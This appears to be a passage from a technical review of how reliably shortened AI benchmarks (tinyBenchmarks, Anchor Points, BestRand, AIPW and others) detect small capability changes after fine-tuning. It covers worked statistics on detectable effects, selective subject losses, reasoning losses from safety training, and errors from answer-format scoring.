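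Takayama and Shimizu observed the effect of this weighting in real data. On high school government and politics questions, models that gave the correct answers similar average probabilities differed noticeably in estimated ability, and models derived from Mistral formed a separate band. When they weighted the probabilities by discrimination, the bands nearly merged. They note that this merging follows from the equation and is not evidence that the model families had become alike.

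## Shortened AI benchmarks and the differences they can rank

Developers build most shortened benchmarks by using the past answers of a set of models, called source models, to find items that resemble one another. They usually judge a shortened benchmark by how closely it reproduces a model's full score, or by how well it ranks a large set of models. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is harder, because the two scores may differ by only a point or two.

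### How developers choose the items

Random sampling, the simplest method, gives every item the same chance of selection and uses the share of right answers to estimate the full score. It needs no source models and doesn't systematically overestimate or underestimate the score. But developers often draw one subset and reuse it for every model, so a bad draw affects all later results. *HoloCosm* (2026) reports that random sampling does well on average, but that ten random draws from the same benchmark could differ substantially in quality.

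Stratified sampling takes nearly equal numbers of items from each subject. For 100 MMLU items, this means two from 43 of the subjects and one from each of the other 14. Stratifying often improves precision only slightly. If a model's accuracy is 65% on average and varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, stratifying lowers the standard error of its score by only about 5%. For a capability check, stratifying helps more when the change in accuracy varies more between subjects, as when fine-tuning lowers accuracy in only some of them.

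In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) choose the items using past results from a set of source models. They take each model's confidence, the probability it assigns to the right option, and calculate how strongly confidence on each pair of items correlates across the models. If models that are confident on one item are also confident on the other, asking both adds little. A clustering program then picks a fixed number of items, the anchor points, so that the other items correlate as strongly as possible with their nearest anchor. A new model's score is its average confidence on the anchors, with each anchor weighted by the share of the benchmark's items in its cluster.

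Vivek and colleagues tested the method on six language tasks with 87 combinations of model and prompt. They used ten combinations to choose tests of 1 to 30 items, then ranked the other 77 on those tests. Rank agreement with the full benchmark, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.61 across these test sizes, compared with 0.53 for randomly chosen items. The advantage levels off as the test approaches 100 items, and random sampling can do better than the method on larger tests. The weighted score is meant to rank models, so it may not be close to their accuracy.

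For tinyBenchmarks, Polo and colleagues adapted the clustering to benchmarks that record only right and wrong answers. One version groups items that the same source models got right. The version they recommend groups items by properties estimated with item response theory, using a logistic model with several abilities instead of one. Each item is described by a discrimination for every ability and a difficulty term, up to 16 numbers in all. Items with similar numbers are clustered into 100 groups, and the test includes the item closest to the centre of each group. Its weight is again the group's share of the benchmark. An item that represents 280 of 14,000 items has a weight of 2%, so a model that stops answering it correctly loses two percentage points from its weighted score.

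### The tinyBenchmarks estimate

The weighted answers already give an estimate of the full score. If $S$ is the set of selected items, $w_j$ an item's weight and $u_j$ the model's result on it (1 or 0), the estimate is

$$A = \sum_{j\in S} w_j u_j$$

A second estimate uses the item response model to fill in the answers to questions that nobody asked. The selected items, possibly along with items from other benchmarks, yield an estimate of the new model's abilities. These give a predicted chance of success $\hat{P}_j$ on every remaining item. With $N$ items in the full benchmark, the second estimate is

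$$B = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j\in S} u_j + \sum_{j\notin S}\hat{P}_j\right)$$

Suppose a model gets 63 of the 100 selected items right, and the predictions for the other 13,900 average 66%. Then $B$ is 66.0%. The observed answers make up less than 1% of the total, so $B$ comes almost entirely from the predictions.

$A$ is vulnerable to chance because it rests on 100 answers. $B$ varies less but is wrong if the item response model fits badly, and asking more questions does not fully cure that. Polo and colleagues therefore combine the two:

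$$\widehat{\text{score}} = \lambda A + (1-\lambda)B, \qquad \lambda = \frac{b^2}{v/n+b^2}$$

Here $b$ is the typical error of the item response model's predictions, which they measure on source models left out of the fit, and $v/n$ is the variance of a score based on $n$ items. For clustered items they divide $v$ by four, which assumes that careful selection halves the random error. With 100 items, an accuracy of 65% and a typical prediction error of three points, $\lambda$ is 0.61. If $A$ is 62%, the combined estimate is 63.6%. With randomly chosen items $\lambda$ would be 0.28, and the estimate would give the predictions more weight.

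Polo and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks or collections of benchmarks. The largest test used 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with about 29,000 items from six benchmarks, including MMLU. They used three quarters of the models as sources and the rest as test cases, which were chosen at random in one version and were the most recent models in another. Two smaller tests used 30 models on HELM, a collection of ten benchmarks, and 100 models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 judges the answers.

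With 100 items per benchmark, the best methods had an average error of about two points overall and 1.9 points for recent models on MMLU. Of 99 test models examined more closely, only one had an error above four points, and its accuracy was extremely low.

For comparison, 100 randomly chosen items give an average error of 3.8 points when a model's accuracy is 65%. Random sampling would need about 360 items to reduce that error to two points, so the method saves a lot of work when estimating one model's score.

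### From the error of one score to the error of a change

Suppose the scores before and after fine-tuning are each off by two points. If both are too high or both are too low, the errors cancel and the measured change is right. If one is too high and the other too low, the measured change is off by four points, so a real loss of two points could look like a loss of six or a gain of two.

The correlation $\rho$ between the two errors determines which outcome is typical. If each error has a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, the error of the change has a standard deviation of

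$$\sigma_e\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

An average error of two points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 points if the errors follow a normal curve. The table shows the consequences for a capability check.

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the measured change | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 points | 9.9 points |
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 7.0 points |
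| 0.7 | 1.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 0.9 | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 0.96 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |

A shortened benchmark with the same published accuracy could therefore have a minimum detectable effect of two points or of ten. With random items, the correlation between two versions' estimation errors equals the correlation between their answers across the benchmark, which is about 0.7 for the model that lost eight answers and gained six. If tinyBenchmarks preserved this correlation, its 100 items would have a minimum detectable effect of 5.4 points, about half the 10.5 points for 100 random items.

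But careful selection may make the errors in two versions' scores less correlated. A random subset can be slightly too easy for every model, which raises all their scores together. Choosing representative items removes much of this shared error, which would have cancelled anyway when one version's score was subtracted from the other's. The remaining error may be more specific to each version and cancel less.

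Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, tested tinyBenchmarks on closely related models. They trained ten models with seven billion parameters on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting values. The models were almost equal on all 10,042 HellaSwag items but looked much more different on the 100 items tinyBenchmarks selected.

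| Benchmark | Average score, full benchmark | Average score, tinyBenchmarks | Standard deviation between models, full benchmark | Standard deviation between models, tinyBenchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 68.8% | 0.2 points | 2.4 points |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 39.7% | 42.3% | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 4.6% | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |

The tinyBenchmarks averages are reasonably accurate, with errors between 0.5 and 2.6 points. But the difference between two of these models on HellaSwag would have a standard deviation of 3.4 points with the short test, compared with 0.3 on the full benchmark. The 3.4-point figure is close to the first row of the earlier table, where errors don't cancel. A fine-tuned model and its parent are usually more alike than these models, so their errors may cancel better. Still, this result is a strong reason not to infer a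 small change from two estimates that each look accurate.

Madaan and colleagues also compared 70 models of varying strength. The short test reversed the order of up to 12% of all model pairs, depending on the benchmark, and reversals were more common among the better models. The researchers concluded that these short tests are promising for estimating an average score but advised against using them to compare models.

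### Which pairs a short test can rank

In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) examined how far apart two models have to be before a shortened benchmark ranks them reliably. They used published results for 366 models on MMLU and for 470 models on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard. The models' accuracy varied widely, for example from 10% to 59% on MMLU-Pro.

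The researchers compared six ways of choosing items. Two were plain random sampling and random sampling stratified by subject. The other four used source models: Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks, stratification by the models' confidence, and a method that spreads items as evenly as possible. They tested tinyBenchmarks' choice of items without its predictions for unasked questions, after early experiments gave similar results with and without them. Most tests had between 10 and 1,000 items. Up to 300 models served as sources, and the rest were test cases. The researchers repeated everything 50 times with new random divisions of models and items.

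For each pair of test models, they checked whether the model with the higher full score also scored higher on the short test. They then grouped the pairs by their difference on the full benchmark, in steps of half a point. If $\Delta_{\text{full}}$ is that difference and $\Delta_{\text{short}}$ the difference on the short test, the agreement for a group $B$ is

$$\text{agreement}(B) = \Pr\left(\Delta_{\text{short}}>0 \mid \Delta_{\text{full}}\in B\right)$$

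The minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD) is the smallest difference at which agreement reaches 80%. An MDAD of 5 means that when two models differ by about five points, the short test ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. The formula counts ties as failures, and ties are common when a score is the number of right answers out of ten.

| Benchmark | Items | Method | MDAD |
|---|---|---|---|
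| MMLU | 10 | Random sampling | 20 points |
| MMLU | 10 | tinyBenchmarks | 12.5 points |
| MMLU | 500 | Random sampling | 2 points |
| MMLU | 500 | tinyBenchmarks | 2 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 10 | Anchor Points | 6 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 10 | tinyBenchmarks | 16 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100 | tinyBenchmarks | 4 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1,000 | tinyBenchmarks | 1 point |

Anchor Points did best on the smallest tests, but no method with ten items had an MDAD below 3 points on MMLU or 3.5 on MMLU-Pro. (For BIG-Bench Hard, the paper's abstract gives a limit of 4 points and its results section gives 6.) When two models were two points apart on MMLU-Pro, no ten-item test ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time. With 500 items, several methods, including random sampling, exceeded 90%.

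With about 250 items or more, random sampling was competitive with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks. On GPQA, which has 448 items, it became competitive at 200. Anchor Points was the worst method at 1,000 items, and Yauney and colleagues suspect this is because its clusters were uneven. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of its 1,000 clusters contained a single item, while the largest tenth held half of the benchmark, so a few selected items had to represent a great many others.

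A method's error for single models is a poor guide to how well it ranks models, because errors can cancel when two models are compared. With 100 MMLU-Pro items, for example, Anchor Points had a larger average error than random sampling but a lower MDAD.

Models that differ widely are easier to rank, so Yauney and colleagues also looked at a narrower group of 32 instruction-tuned models with eight billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points. Since 51% of the pairs of models differed by no more than 5 points, the short test was unlikely to rank those pairs reliably. With 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, which still left 21% of the pairs too close to rank. A fine-tuned model and its parent can easily differ by less than most of these pairs do.

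The researchers also tested whether a short test predicts rankings on new questions of the same kind. They divided each benchmark in half and selected items from only one half. When they made one short test for the whole benchmark, the MDAD was almost the same for both halves. When they made a separate short test for each subject, it was modestly higher for the new questions. Overfitting to the particular questions was therefore a minor problem.

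### The right order and a significant difference

An MDAD of two points is a much weaker standard than a minimum detectable effect of two points, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve 80%. The MDAD requires only that the better model usually scores higher, by any amount, while the minimum detectable effect requires that its lead usually be statistically significant.

If the difference on the short test is normally distributed around the true difference with standard deviation $S$, the better model comes out ahead 80% of the time when the true difference is $0.84\,S$, so this is the MDAD. The minimum detectable effect is $2.80\,S$, as before, or 3.3 times the MDAD. An MDAD of 2 points corresponds to a minimum detectable effect of about 6.7 points, and an MDAD of 5 to about 17. If a model's true loss equals the MDAD, a two-sided 5% test will detect it only about 13% of the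 time.

If a fine-tuned model and its parent have a discordance rate of 0.14 and the true accuracy loss is 3.1 points, a test of 100 random items will rank them correctly 80% of the time, even though its minimum detectable effect is 10.5 points. The other 20% of the time, the fine-tuned model will seem to have gained accuracy or stayed the same.

The MDAD also leaves out pairs with no difference in accuracy. If fine-tuning leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, one version will usually still score higher on a short test. This is acceptable when the goal is to choose the better of two candidates, because equally accurate candidates are equally good choices. But in a capability check, the difference in scores is a false sign of damage or improvement.

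In their survey, Ling and colleagues recommend leaving a comparison unresolved if the items can't reliably separate the two models. They also note that no degree of shortening is safe for every benchmark, since a subset that preserves the overall ranking may still reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Some newer tests keep adding items until a comparison is settled. They can stop early when the two models' scores are far apart, but may need almost the full benchmark when the scores are close.

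### From metabench to the methods of 2026

After tinyBenchmarks, researchers tried other ways of choosing items and predicting the full score. In 2025 Kipnis and colleagues published metabench, which selects items from several benchmarks at once. As Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) describe it in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, metabench fits an item response model, divides the source models' range of ability into sections, and picks the most informative item for each section. A flexible regression then converts the answers into a predicted score. It needs many source models to fit well, and it tended to do worse than other methods when Bowyer and colleagues had only a few dozen.

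Bowyer and colleagues propose a method that does not use item response theory. It first picks the item most closely related to the source models' total scores. It then adds items that are closely related to the total but only loosely related to those already chosen, so that each contributes new information. Finally, a regression predicts a model's full score from its answers to the chosen items and from pairs of those answers. The regression penalises large coefficients to avoid fitting quirks of the source models.

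They tested this method on 13 right-or-wrong benchmarks, using subsets of 5% to 15% of the items. With 30 or 50 source models, the method had smaller errors and ranked models better than Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks. With very few source models, the broader selection of tinyBenchmarks gave smaller errors but still ranked models less well. The new regression also improved the older methods' predictions when used with the items those methods chose. However, a 5% subset of MMLU contains about 700 items, so these tests are often much longer than the 100-item version of tinyBenchmarks.

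Bowyer and colleagues found that their regression method tends to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest. A capability check that uses regression may therefore make a fall in accuracy near either end of the range look smaller than it is.

*Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepCore, a method for shortening new benchmarks, which few models have taken. RepCore uses the source models' hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model computes its next word. These contain more information than whether an answer was right or wrong. A small neural network translates the hidden states of different models into a common form, and a clustering program uses the result to choose representative benchmark items. The model under test answers only those items.

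BestRand stays much closer to random sampling. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, showed that most random subsets give small errors but a few give large ones. The bad subsets are often too easy or too hard for nearly all models, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. BestRand tries to avoid such subsets in four steps:

1. Draw a random pool four times as large as the intended test.
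2. Run five source models on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of the intended size from the pool.
4. Keep the subset on which the five models' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool.

For a test of 100 items, this takes 2,000 answers from the source models, and every later model answers only the 100.

The table gives average errors for single scores, in points. All the test models were left out of the selection, but they came from the same general mix of models as the sources. (Specialised models and models much stronger than the sources raise separate problems.)

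| Test | Source models | Items | Random sampling | tinyBenchmarks | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepCore, GSM8K | 10 | 20 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| RepCore, GSM8K | 10 | 50 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| RepCore, BIG-Bench Hard | 10 | 50 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| BestRand, 44 text benchmarks | 5 | 5% of each | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| BestRand, 44 text benchmarks | 5 | 20% of each | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

In the BestRand comparison, tinyBenchmarks did slightly worse than random sampling, which seems to contradict the results of Polo and colleagues. The number of source models probably explains much of the difference. Polo and colleagues had almost 300 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, while the BestRand comparison used five, which is too few to estimate item properties well. When Ling and colleagues gave all the methods hundreds or thousands of source models, the methods that learn from past answers improved,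 and BestRand was about level with the best of them. Random sampling or BestRand is therefore the better choice for a researcher with few source models, but one with a large archive of results can also consider the methods that learn from past answers.

The improvements are useful but modest. On the 5% subsets, BestRand's average error was 15% lower than that of random sampling, about the same gain as adding 38% more random questions. It did more to prevent large errors, roughly halving their chance compared with random sampling and two other strong methods. But BestRand mainly targets the error that all models share, and a before-and-after comparison on the same items already removes much of that error, so its advantage in a capability check may be smaller than these figures suggest.

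An accurate total score can also hide wrong predictions for individual items. With 20 items from BIG-Bench Hard, RepCore and tinyBenchmarks had nearly the same average error in predicting the total score. But tinyBenchmarks was about nine percentage points less accurate at predicting individual items, so more of its mistakes must have cancelled out. Researchers therefore need real answers rather than predicted ones to count lost and gained answers.

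Researchers running a capability check may already know the original model's answers to the full benchmark, which is information these general methods lack. If the model got 65% right, they can draw 65 of the 100 items at random from those it got right and 35 from those it got wrong, so that the sample's "before" score matches the full benchmark's exactly. For the model that lost eight answers and gained six, this lowers the standard error of the change from 3.7 to 3.5 points and the minimum detectable effect from 10.5 to 9.7 points. The improvement is small because most of the uncertainty is about which right answers the model loses and which wrong ones it corrects, and researchers can't tell that from the original model's results.

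## When fine-tuning changes a model in ways the selected questions miss

A benchmark can be shortened by using source models' answers to choose which questions to keep. This works for a new model if the same questions are easy and hard for it as for the source models. Fine-tuning can break that pattern by lowering a model's performance in one subject but not others, or by changing how it writes its answers. The shortened benchmark can then miss a loss, or show one that isn't there, even if it was accurate for every source model.

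### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one test to different groups, such as speakers of two languages. A test is measurement invariant if people with the same true ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) uses a definition that Meredith published in 1993:

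$$F(X \mid \xi=y,\,g) = F(X \mid \xi=y)$$

Here $X$ is the observed score, $\xi$ the true ability, $g$ the group, and $F$ the distribution of scores. Once you know the ability, the group doesn't help you predict the score. For a capability check, the two groups are the source models and the fine-tuned models.

When a single item breaks this rule, psychologists call it differential item functioning. Suppose a history item and a chemistry item both have a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5. Source models with an ability of 1.0 answer each correctly half the time. A model that has lost much of its chemistry knowledge may still answer the history item correctly 50% of the time but the chemistry item only 10% of the time. For this model, the chemistry item has an effective difficulty of about 2.5.

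A weaker standard, metric invariance, requires only that scores on each item depend equally strongly on ability in both groups, and allows the item's difficulty to differ between them. That isn't enough here, because a researcher could mistake a shift in the difficulty of some items for a change in overall ability.

Standard tests for differential item functioning compare test-takers of equal ability from two groups. Dhar and colleagues did not run such tests on their translated benchmarks because language affects a model's overall performance, leaving no clear way to match models on ability. Fine-tuning creates the same difficulty, because if a model has lost its knowledge of chemistry, its overall ability depends on whether chemistry is counted. There is also usually only one fine-tuned model, too few to estimate how fine-tuned models as a group perform on each item.

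Researchers can still test a whole set of items at once. On 50 chemistry items like the one above, a model with an ability of 1.0 should get about 25 right, with a standard error of 3.5. A score of five would be very strong evidence that these items no longer fit. If the original model has answered the same 50 items, researchers can simply compare the two sets of answers, which is easier and doesn't require item response theory.

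### How predicted answers can hide selective damage

Suppose a test has 98 history items and two chemistry items, all with the same difficulty and discrimination as before. The model that lost its chemistry knowledge gets about 49 of the 100 right instead of 50, so its estimated ability drops from 1.00 to 0.98. With that estimate, the item response model predicts 49% accuracy on the chemistry items left out of the test, when the actual accuracy is 10%.

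The purely model-based estimate in tinyBenchmarks consists almost entirely of predicted answers, since the 100 observed answers cover only 0.7% of the 14,000 questions. When a model gets a question wrong that it used to get right, its estimated ability also falls, which lowers the predictions for other questions, but this spreads a concentrated loss thinly across the benchmark. Polo and colleagues recommend estimating abilities from several benchmarks together, which makes the estimate more stable but can dilute the effect of damage to one of them.

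For example, a model might lose 12 points on MMLU and none on five other benchmarks, and be tested on 100 items from each. If all the items depend on a single ability and are otherwise similar, the ability estimate reflects the average loss across the six benchmarks, so the model-based estimate shows a loss of only about two points on MMLU. The combined estimate also uses the observed MMLU answers directly. If they get a weight of 0.61, as in the earlier example, it shows a loss of about eight points. Using several abilities, as tinyBenchmarks does, should reduce how much the other benchmarks hide the MMLU loss.

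The formula sets the weight on the observed answers using the item response model's typical error for source models. If that error is three points for the source models but six for a fine-tuned one, the best weight would be 0.86. The formula would still give 0.61 because it doesn't account for how the fine-tuned model differs from the sources.

A fine-tuned model's real answers to the selected items help only if those items reflect the damage. Each selected item stands for a cluster of items that had similar properties among the source models, and a cluster can mix subjects. Suppose a history item stands for 140 items, half of them in chemistry. A model could forget all the chemistry in that cluster and its estimated score wouldn't change. If the selected item came from chemistry instead, the same model would appear to have forgotten the history in that cluster too.

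Random sampling doesn't have this bias, whatever the pattern of damage.

### Tests on specialised and stronger models

Polo and colleagues tested their method on 40 hand-picked models that developers had specialised for fields such as code, biology or finance. They expected these models to do well in some MMLU subjects and relatively badly in others. The method became clearly less accurate when it grouped items by which source models got them right, but was only slightly affected when it grouped them by their estimated properties. This is one reason they chose that second version for the published tests.

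This is encouraging, since many capability checks also involve specialised models. But the researchers measured errors in single scores, not in the difference between a model and its parent.

They also warn that errors will probably be larger for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly. They were thinking of changes in architecture or pretraining data, but safety training could have a similar effect if it led a model to refuse easy questions containing an alarming word while still solving hard, neutral ones. They advise regularly updating the items and their estimated properties with results from newer models. For a capability check, this would help most if some of those models had similar fine-tuning.

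Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how well benchmark prediction works when new models are stronger than the source models. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one version, they chose the source models at random, and in the other, they used the weakest half of the models to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on seven benchmarks with 30 source models, using 10% of the items. The table gives average errors in points.

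| Method | Similar models, Zhang and colleagues (100 items) | Stronger models, Zhang and colleagues (100 items) | Similar models, Bowyer and colleagues (10% of items) | Stronger models, Bowyer and colleagues (10% of items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| AIPW | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Anchor Points | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
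| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.0 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 10.5 |

The methods that did best on similar models were among the worst on stronger ones. The average error of the regression method that Bowyer and colleagues propose rose from 1.5 points to 10.5. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, going from 50 to 200 questions reduced the error of random sampling combined with regression only from 13.6 points to 11.1, while the error of plain random sampling fell from 4.6 to 2.0. Extra questions help little because a regression fitted to weak models has no examples of high scores to learn from.

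AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method that beat random sampling on stronger models, and in the 2026 test its lead was within the margin of error. It starts from a random subsample and learns to predict the new model's result on each item from the source models' results on that item. It then uses the predictions to correct the sample for being too easy or too hard:

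$$\widehat{\text{score}} = \bar{u}_{\text{asked}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar{g}_{\text{unasked}}-\bar{g}_{\text{asked}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{u}_{\text{asked}}$ is the model's accuracy on the $n$ sampled items, and each $\bar{g}$ is its average predicted accuracy on a set of items. If a model gets 63% of the sampled items right and the predictions average 64% on those items and 66% on the rest, the sample was probably about two points too hard, and the estimate is 65%. When the predictions are uninformative, the correction is close to zero and the method does about as well as random sampling. As with BestRand, the advantage is probably smaller when a capability check uses the same items before and after fine-tuning.

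Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the source models. For a pair of models, let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of items that both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected if their results were independent. Their similarity is

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

averaged over the source models. For nearly every method except random sampling, errors tended to be larger for less similar models. A researcher could calculate this figure before and after fine-tuning. If it drops, predictions based on the source models deserve less trust.

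The paper also states that random sampling beats the other methods when it has twice as many items. Its averages support this for stronger models but not for similar ones. For similar models, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 items, while random sampling had an error of 3.3 points with 100.

In another test, which is closer to a capability check in one respect, Bowyer and colleagues left whole families of models, such as Llama or Qwen, out of the sources and tested the methods on those families. Most errors rose only slightly, and their own method was almost unaffected. An unfamiliar developer therefore seems to increase error much less than an unfamiliar level of ability does.

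None of these experiments tested models whose safeguards had been deliberately strengthened or removed. Fine-tuned models usually score within the range of the source models, so errors of ten points may be rare. But the experiments did not measure how accurate the methods are when training has damaged only some of a model's capabilities, and the link between similarity and error is a reason for caution.

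### A large loss in one subject

Even the full benchmark can hide a severe loss if researchers report only the average. The usual MMLU score is the unweighted average of accuracy in 57 subjects. If fine-tuning lowers accuracy in one subject by 40 points and doesn't change the others, the score drops by 40/57, or about 0.7 points.

A small subsample may contain no items from the damaged subject at all. If every subject had the same number of items, 100 random items would miss it with a probability of

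$$\left(1-\frac{1}{57}\right)^{100} \approx 17\%$$

The smallest MMLU subjects have only about 100 items each, out of 14,079, and a random sample of 100 items would miss any one of these subjects about 49% of the time. A stratified sample always includes one or two items from each subject, but that is too few to reveal damage confined to one subject. Suppose fine-tuning changes the model's answers from right to wrong on 42% of a subject's items and from wrong to right on 2%. If the sample contains two items from that subject, both will change from right to wrong only 18% of the time.

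Researchers need far fewer items to detect a loss in one subject if they test that subject directly. According to the formula for paired tests, detecting an average loss of 0.7 points with a discordance rate of 0.14 takes about 22,000 items, more than MMLU contains. Detecting the 40-point loss takes about 22 items from the affected subject.

Researchers rarely know in advance which subject that is. If they test all 57 separately at the 5% level, they should expect about three false alarms from a model that hasn't changed. Dividing the threshold by 57 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but raises the requirement to nearly 50 items per subject, or about 2,700 in all. Researchers can use fewer items if they choose, before the test, a few subjects that the training is likely to affect. After training a model to refuse questions about dangerous biology, for example, they could test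 ordinary biology thoroughly and sample the other subjects lightly.

The effects of safety training can be very selective. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions on a single harmless topic. When the topic was mathematics, the models refused about 95% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A capability check without mathematics questions could not have detected these refusals.

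### Abilities that the benchmark does not test

Testing every subject in a benchmark still leaves out abilities that none of its questions require. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites Lin and colleagues, who found losses in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. MMLU has no translation tasks, so a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that a model can still translate as well as before.

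*Safety Tax* shows how much the choice of test matters when measuring reasoning. The table gives the accuracy on each test of s1.1-32B and of the ordinary instruction-tuned model its developers built it from.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH-500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% |
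| After safety training with long reasoning | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% |

After training with long reasoning, the model's scores fell by ten points on AIME, seven on GPQA and four on MATH-500. The AIME figure is the least certain, because that test has 30 problems and the loss amounts to three of them. The results for short refusals are much clearer, with the model scoring lower on all three tests than it did before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of damage in two other reasoning models, whose GPQA accuracy fell by about 15 points each.

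The loss may have occurred because the short, fixed thoughts in the training data taught the model to stop reasoning at length. If so, the model might have kept most of its factual knowledge, and a benchmark of simple recall questions would have shown a much smaller loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* offers some indirect support. It reports that average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher with safety examples rewritten to resemble the model's own output than with the original short refusals. The loss also tended to be larger when the training examples differed more from the model's usual output. A safety method that preserved reasoning in one model may therefore damage it in another, even with identical training data.

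Studies of answer quality after safeguards fail also show that the loss depends on the task, though they mostly alter the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Nikolić and colleagues compared such answers with those the model gave before refusal training, and found relative losses in mathematics accuracy from almost nothing to 92%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues later tested stronger models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), and found an average relative loss of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but only 12.0% on biology questions that depend mostly on recall. The strongest model lost 7.7% on average across five multiple-choice benchmarks, but a preliminary experiment on an agent task, in which a model works through many steps by itself, found a loss of 40%. Zhu and colleagues treat the link between reasoning demands and loss as suggestive because they used only five benchmarks.

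Agent tasks could suffer more because small losses compound over many steps. If a task has 50 steps and the model completes each one correctly 99% of the time, it finishes the whole task without an error 61% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers the success rate per step to 98%, the model finishes without an error only 36% of the time. The effect may be smaller in practice because real agents can correct some of their mistakes, but a check with short questions could easily miss the one-point loss that causes it.

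Right-or-wrong scoring can miss losses in long answers, because an essay or a medical explanation can become vaguer or less complete without becoming wrong. Singh excluded such tasks from his analysis of compressed models for this reason, and says his results don't apply to them. Paired comparisons still work with graded scores. Researchers subtract the two grades for each question and use the standard deviation of the differences in place of $\sqrt{d}$. If grades run from 0 to 10 and the differences have a standard deviation of 2, a test with 100 questions has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.6 grade points. This figure accounts for variation from the choice of questions, but not for systematic grader error, such as a preference for longer answers.

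### Lost knowledge and lost answer format

Scores can be badly wrong when a program has to find the answer in a model's text. In Singh's case, one model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% under a different extraction rule. The stricter rule counted 617 of 1,000 replies as having no valid answer, although 336 of them were correct. In a small follow-up with one model, Singh changed the test settings in five ways and counted how many answers flipped between right and wrong. Each change flipped 0.8 to 1.6 times as many answers as compressing the model did.

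*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on all 1,319 GSM8K test items. The same Qwen3-8B replies scored 90.4% when the scoring program took the last number in each reply, 87.9% when it required a number after a special marker, and 54.6% when it searched for certain phrases and equals signs.

Using the same scoring rule before and after fine-tuning can still give misleading results if the training changes where a model puts its answer. *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on saving computation by skipping some of a model's layers, describes a modified model that had started to add a confidence figure after its answers. If a reply gave the answer 594 with 95% confidence, a rule that takes the last number would read 95. The stricter rule, which looks for a number right after a marker, couldn't read a fifth of the original model's replies because they lacked the marker or had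 something else after it, such as a dollar sign. The last-number rule showed a loss of 5.5 points, and the strict rule showed a gain of 5.3. Using the strict rule where it could read an answer and the last number otherwise showed a loss of 3.3 points, so the strict rule alone would have made a worse model look improved.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, separates the two effects by scoring the same replies twice. The first score comes from a standard scoring program, and the second from a program that accepts an answer either in a box (a typesetting command often used for final answers) or in the text. The measured change then splits into two parts:

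$$\Delta_{\text{reported}} = \Delta_{\text{answers}} + \Delta_{\text{format}}$$

The second program, which also reads answers outside the box, gives $\Delta_{\text{answers}}$, and the rest of the measured change is due to format. On 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge, training on mathematics appeared to raise Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 30.6 points. With the second program, the gain was only 9.8 points. The other 20.8 points came from a change of format, because the original model had often given the right letter in a sentence and the trained model put it in a box.

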